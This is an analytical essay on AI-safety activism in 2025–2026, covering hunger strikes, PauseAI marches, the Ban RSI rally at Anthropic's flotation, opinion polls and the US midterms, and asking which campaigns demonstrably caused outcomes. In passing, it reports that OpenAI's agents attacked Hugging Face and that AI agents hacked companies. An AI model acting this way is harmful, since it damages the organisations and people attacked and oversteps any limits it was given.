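Trazzi had a narrower demand than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would pause if every other leading company did. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would be open to such a pause. Stop The AI Race, the group Trazzi later organised, mentioned the demand and Hassabis's statement together in its invitation to its next protest.

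Hassabis made the remark four months after the fast, and there is no record of him mentioning the strikers as a reason. If the fast did cause the remark, it is the most successful AI hunger strike so far, but he might have given an interviewer the same answer in 2024. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and had long said that he would prefer slower progress. The commitment was also easy to make, because it binds nobody until every rival agrees. The strike may have made the question an obvious one to ask, but only the people who asked it could confirm that.

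### Marches

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, held outside DeepMind's London office in 2023. One was Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK and recalled the day in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By the summer of 2025, a protest at the same company drew a few dozen people, who accused Google of breaking a promise to publish its safety tests on time. That August, PauseAI got 60 British parliamentarians to sign a letter making the same complaint. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

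The march of 28 February 2026 was much larger. PauseAI (2026) described it as a demand that AI companies' chief executives publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Many of the marchers had other concerns. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators worried about AI companies copying their work, people worried about how much water data centres use, and a speech about Apple's App Store that hardly touched on AI. One marcher mentioned extinction, and added that he was "not a luddite". The organisers wanted this mixture, and PauseAI UK considers the march a great success of coalition building. Because the marchers' concerns were so mixed, we can't count all 300 or so of them as people moved by the argument about superintelligence.

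Estimates of the march's size differ enormously. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, puts the crowd in the thousands. Three weeks later, Stop The AI Race marched past three companies in San Francisco to ask for the conditional pause that Hassabis had accepted (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). In July the novelist Robin Sloan joined a bigger march there, with a marching band, and found it "goofy and polite". Sloan wrote that if people can't pause AI, they are less sovereign than they imagine.

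| March in 2026 | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| London, 28 February | 500 over the day, including the assembly | Pull The Plug |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Dozens | Campbell |
| San Francisco, July | Low hundreds | Sloan |
| London, 21 November | Hundreds | Anadolu Agency |
| London, 21 November | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| London, 5 December | Hundreds | Mills |

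The sign-up page for the March protest lists 189 people as having attended, while Campbell saw dozens. Sign-up pages usually overstate turnout because people register but stay at home. For the 21 November rally, the lower figure is safer to use because it comes from an established news agency.

These crowds are small for London, but they are growing, with a jump in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. Miller said that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed" because Jacob Coxon had said publicly that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. News about AI agents hacking companies had appeared at about the same time. PauseAI had been giving a similar warning for three years, but people seem to have listened only when it came from an insider.

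The earlier protests may still have been useful, because the people Coxon alarmed had an organisation to join. Elmore's claim that small protests lead to big ones could be true in this indirect sense, even if the small protests persuaded few people themselves. Most of the newcomers did not march. If 20,000 people signed up and the November rally drew 1,000, at most 5% of the newcomers attended, and some of the marchers must have been members already.

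### The rally at Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest IPO on record. That day, campaigners including Coxon rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, or RSI. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred, while KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and Pho put it at over 100.

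Ban RSI, the campaign behind the rally, has an unusually precise request, which is to ban large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's for AI research, ideally under an international treaty. Companies would have to build safeguards that make stronger models refuse such work, much as models now refuse to help with hacking, and testers would try to break those safeguards. Research to make AI safer would remain legal if it clearly didn't make AI more powerful. The campaign isn't asking any company to pause alone, and it says AI progress could continue at its "current brisk pace".

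The rule would be hard to apply. Somebody has to decide which models are more powerful than today's. The campaign suggests using a benchmark index and a model's cost, but acknowledges that companies might make a model underperform on purpose. Safety and capability research also overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful.

The organisers chose the day of Anthropic's flotation because they didn't want the news to be only about profits. They had some success, since the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Wall Street Journal* and several other outlets mentioned the protest. Reporters were already going to cover Anthropic that day, so a hundred protesters got far more attention than they would have on an ordinary Thursday. The flotation went ahead, and nothing suggests that the protest put investors off.

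Some of the coverage was about other things, so someone who read about "the Anthropic protests" that evening could have come away with any of several ideas about what the protesters wanted. Police had arrested four people that afternoon, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, while Stop AI's members stayed on with their signs. KQED put the arrests in its headline. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) describes another protest, outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where climate activists, democratic socialists and community groups had signs such as "Stop Tech Oligarchs".

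Tadepalli (2026), a supporter, thought the San Francisco rally was much too friendly to its target, Anthropic. *The pro-Anthropic protest* describes signs with jokes that only insiders would understand, and one that reproached the company for breaking its word: "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Such signs treat Anthropic as an ally that has made a mistake. One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!", then took the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli feared that a reporter would see the rally as an internal dispute and conclude that it wasn't urgent.

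Tadepalli also considers the objection that a harsher protest might alienate Anthropic employees who worry about safety and could be valuable allies. While organising a strike by graduate students at the University of California in 2022, Tadepalli met students who feared upsetting supervisors they liked. The organisers didn't soften their message, and the professors they spoke to understood that it wasn't personal. This is encouraging, but the professors had much less to lose from the strike than Anthropic's employees would from a halt, especially in the week their shares became tradable.

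The speaker who went back to the microphone was also factually right, since Ban RSI doesn't want to shut Anthropic down. Protesters can be angrier without demanding more, but "shut it down" is a much bigger demand, and the experiments on animal rights groups suggest that radical demands lose a group even more support than radical tactics do.

Tadepalli's post contains rare evidence about people inside a company. It quotes Jasmine Sun, who wrote in the *New York Times* the day before the rally that some Anthropic employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models now, even if competitors didn't. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests he thought some of them were listening. But many Anthropic employees know activists socially, so they may have been listening to them in conversation rather than at protests.

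### Elliot Callender's fast

Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began fasting outside the same building. He said the fast was supposed to work because it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if it had to last more than 40 days (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days, and several people gave up their Thanksgiving dinner in solidarity, as Davis reported. Callender was still fasting on 2 December.

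To work, bad press has to reach people whose opinion Anthropic cares about, such as customers, recruits and regulators. The company's prospectus had already warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and they bought the shares anyway, so a striker who repeats that warning reveals nothing new. The strike could still embarrass Anthropic by drawing attention to the fact that it builds the technology it warns about, though the company's standard answer is that less careful competitors would carry on without it.

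We won't be able to tell whether the fast worked just because it ends, since only four of the eight conditions TechSpot lists for ending it concern action by Anthropic or governments. The other four are that Callender's health passes certain limits, Callender finds a better use of the time, someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours. Callender also asked Californians to call the governor's office and demand a special legislative session on RSI. If the office published the number of calls, that would be a better measure of the strike's effect than how long it lasted.

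### Public opinion since 2021

Americans became more worried about AI between late 2022 and August 2023, and their level of concern then changed little through June 2025. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

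The whole rise therefore took place in eight months that included the pause letter, the TIME article and the extinction statement. Those months also included the release of GPT-4 and most of the public's first encounter with ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. The figure hardly moved over the next two years, although campaigning continued and AI kept improving. This pattern fits a single burst of news better than gradual persuasion, but we can't tell from the poll whether people were reacting to the new products or to the warnings about them.

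By late 2026 many Americans were worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In November Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In April 2023 YouGov had found that 46% were concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. Concern about extinction has probably risen a good deal, though less than these two figures suggest, because a threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race.

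All these polls measure how concerned people are about AI, not how high it ranks among their priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But people could rate every goal on the list as extremely important, so their answers don't show how much AI matters to them compared with the cost of living.

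An exit poll at the November 2026 midterms came closer to measuring salience. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a remarkable figure for a subject that barely appeared in most July polls of voters' priorities. But the question named AI, which prompts people to say that it matters. It also combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

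### Congress, the White House and the midterms

The first big legislative fight ended well for AI safety advocates, though perhaps not because of them. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for several years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its author had just publicly suggested that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Within a day, Senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned a compromise she had made over the measure, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Blackburn explained that the compromise would have let technology companies go on exploiting children, creative artists and conservatives, and she didn't mention the risk of extinction.

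Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest towards what campaigners want. Axios reported in September 2026 that he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". This was the week of Coxon's post, but in late 2025 his staff had already published a report on the jobs AI might destroy, and he had called for a moratorium on new data centres. The proposed ban resembles the Statement on Superintelligence. Sanders may have taken the idea from there, but he already distrusted technology companies and could have reached it on his own.

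On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters later reported that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Advocates who work on the inside had asked for audits for years. If public alarm helped bring about the accord, it did not win the marchers the pause they wanted, and Trump has argued against slowing down because China might get ahead. The accord also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack alone would have been enough reason to want auditors.

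Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But he thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although Trump would have to sign it.

This is compatible with the exit poll, because a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote as before. AI is also a poor issue for changing votes, because a worried voter would switch only if the candidates disagreed about it, and few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party handled it better.

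Super PACs are funds that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By Gage's figures, those on the side of AI safety and of populist opposition to AI spent $44.4 million in this election, compared with $27.9 million for those on the technology industry's side. This was unexpected, because part of the case for pressure was that advocates could never match the industry's money.

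*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Two populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom also lost. That record is less impressive than it would be in an ordinary year, because Democrats won in places like Kansas and South Carolina. If each of the 11 already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all of them would have lost about 31% of the time without the groups' efforts. The true figure would be higher, because a national swing moves every race together.

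Voters had a direct say on AI only in local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 of 41 across ten states went against the industry. These votes were as much about power bills, water and noise as about AI, but they could still slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. People who don't think about superintelligence may have done more to delay it than any march has. However, developers might just build the data centres in another country.

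### Which links are documented

The 2026 protests coincided with AI incidents, fears about jobs, anger about data centres and very fast AI progress. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. Because everyone was exposed to all of this at once, there is no comparison group of similar people who missed only the campaigns.

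Even perfect data might not settle how much credit each cause deserves, because causes can strengthen each other. Suppose the Hugging Face attack alone would have raised support for regulation by 2 points and Coxon's resignation alone by 3, but together they raised it by 10 because the attack made the warning believable. The resignation then added 8 points given the attack, but would have added only 3 without it. Both figures are correct, so a campaigner can honestly quote the larger one. The same problem arises with a march that would have achieved nothing in 2023 but achieves something after an incident.

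Failing a control group, the next best evidence is a lawmaker, company or recruit who names the campaign.

| Campaign or event | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Members of the European Parliament called for a summit | They cited the letter |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Von der Leyen raised extinction in a speech | She quoted the statement |
| PauseAI's complaint about Google, 2025 | 60 parliamentarians repeated it | They signed PauseAI's letter |
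| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK | Its director credited Coxon |
| Activists' appeals to Anthropic, 2026 | Amodei urged staff to ignore activists | Sun's report in the *New York Times* |
| Hunger strike at DeepMind, 2025 | Hassabis accepted a conditional pause | Order in time only |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Sanders proposed a ban | Order in time only |
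| Protests and Coxon's resignation, 2026 | The White House accord | Order in time only |

The documented links between campaigns and outcomes all involve statements or sign-ups, not laws or binding commitments. This is partly because statements are easier to trace, since a politician who quotes a sentence reveals its source, while many people shape a law. Even statements can be hard to trace, though. In September 2026, Louise Haigh, deputy to Britain's prime minister, said that the government should "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI. PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street the same day, but it is not known whether Haigh had noticed.

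Campaigners can make their influence easier to trace by asking for something distinctive. If a government tightens AI rules after a march for tighter AI rules, dozens of groups can claim credit. Ban RSI plans to hold its next rally at the California State Capitol on 7 December. If the state's legislators later banned companies from using models stronger than those of 2026 for AI research, it would be hard to explain where they got that limit without mentioning the campaign.
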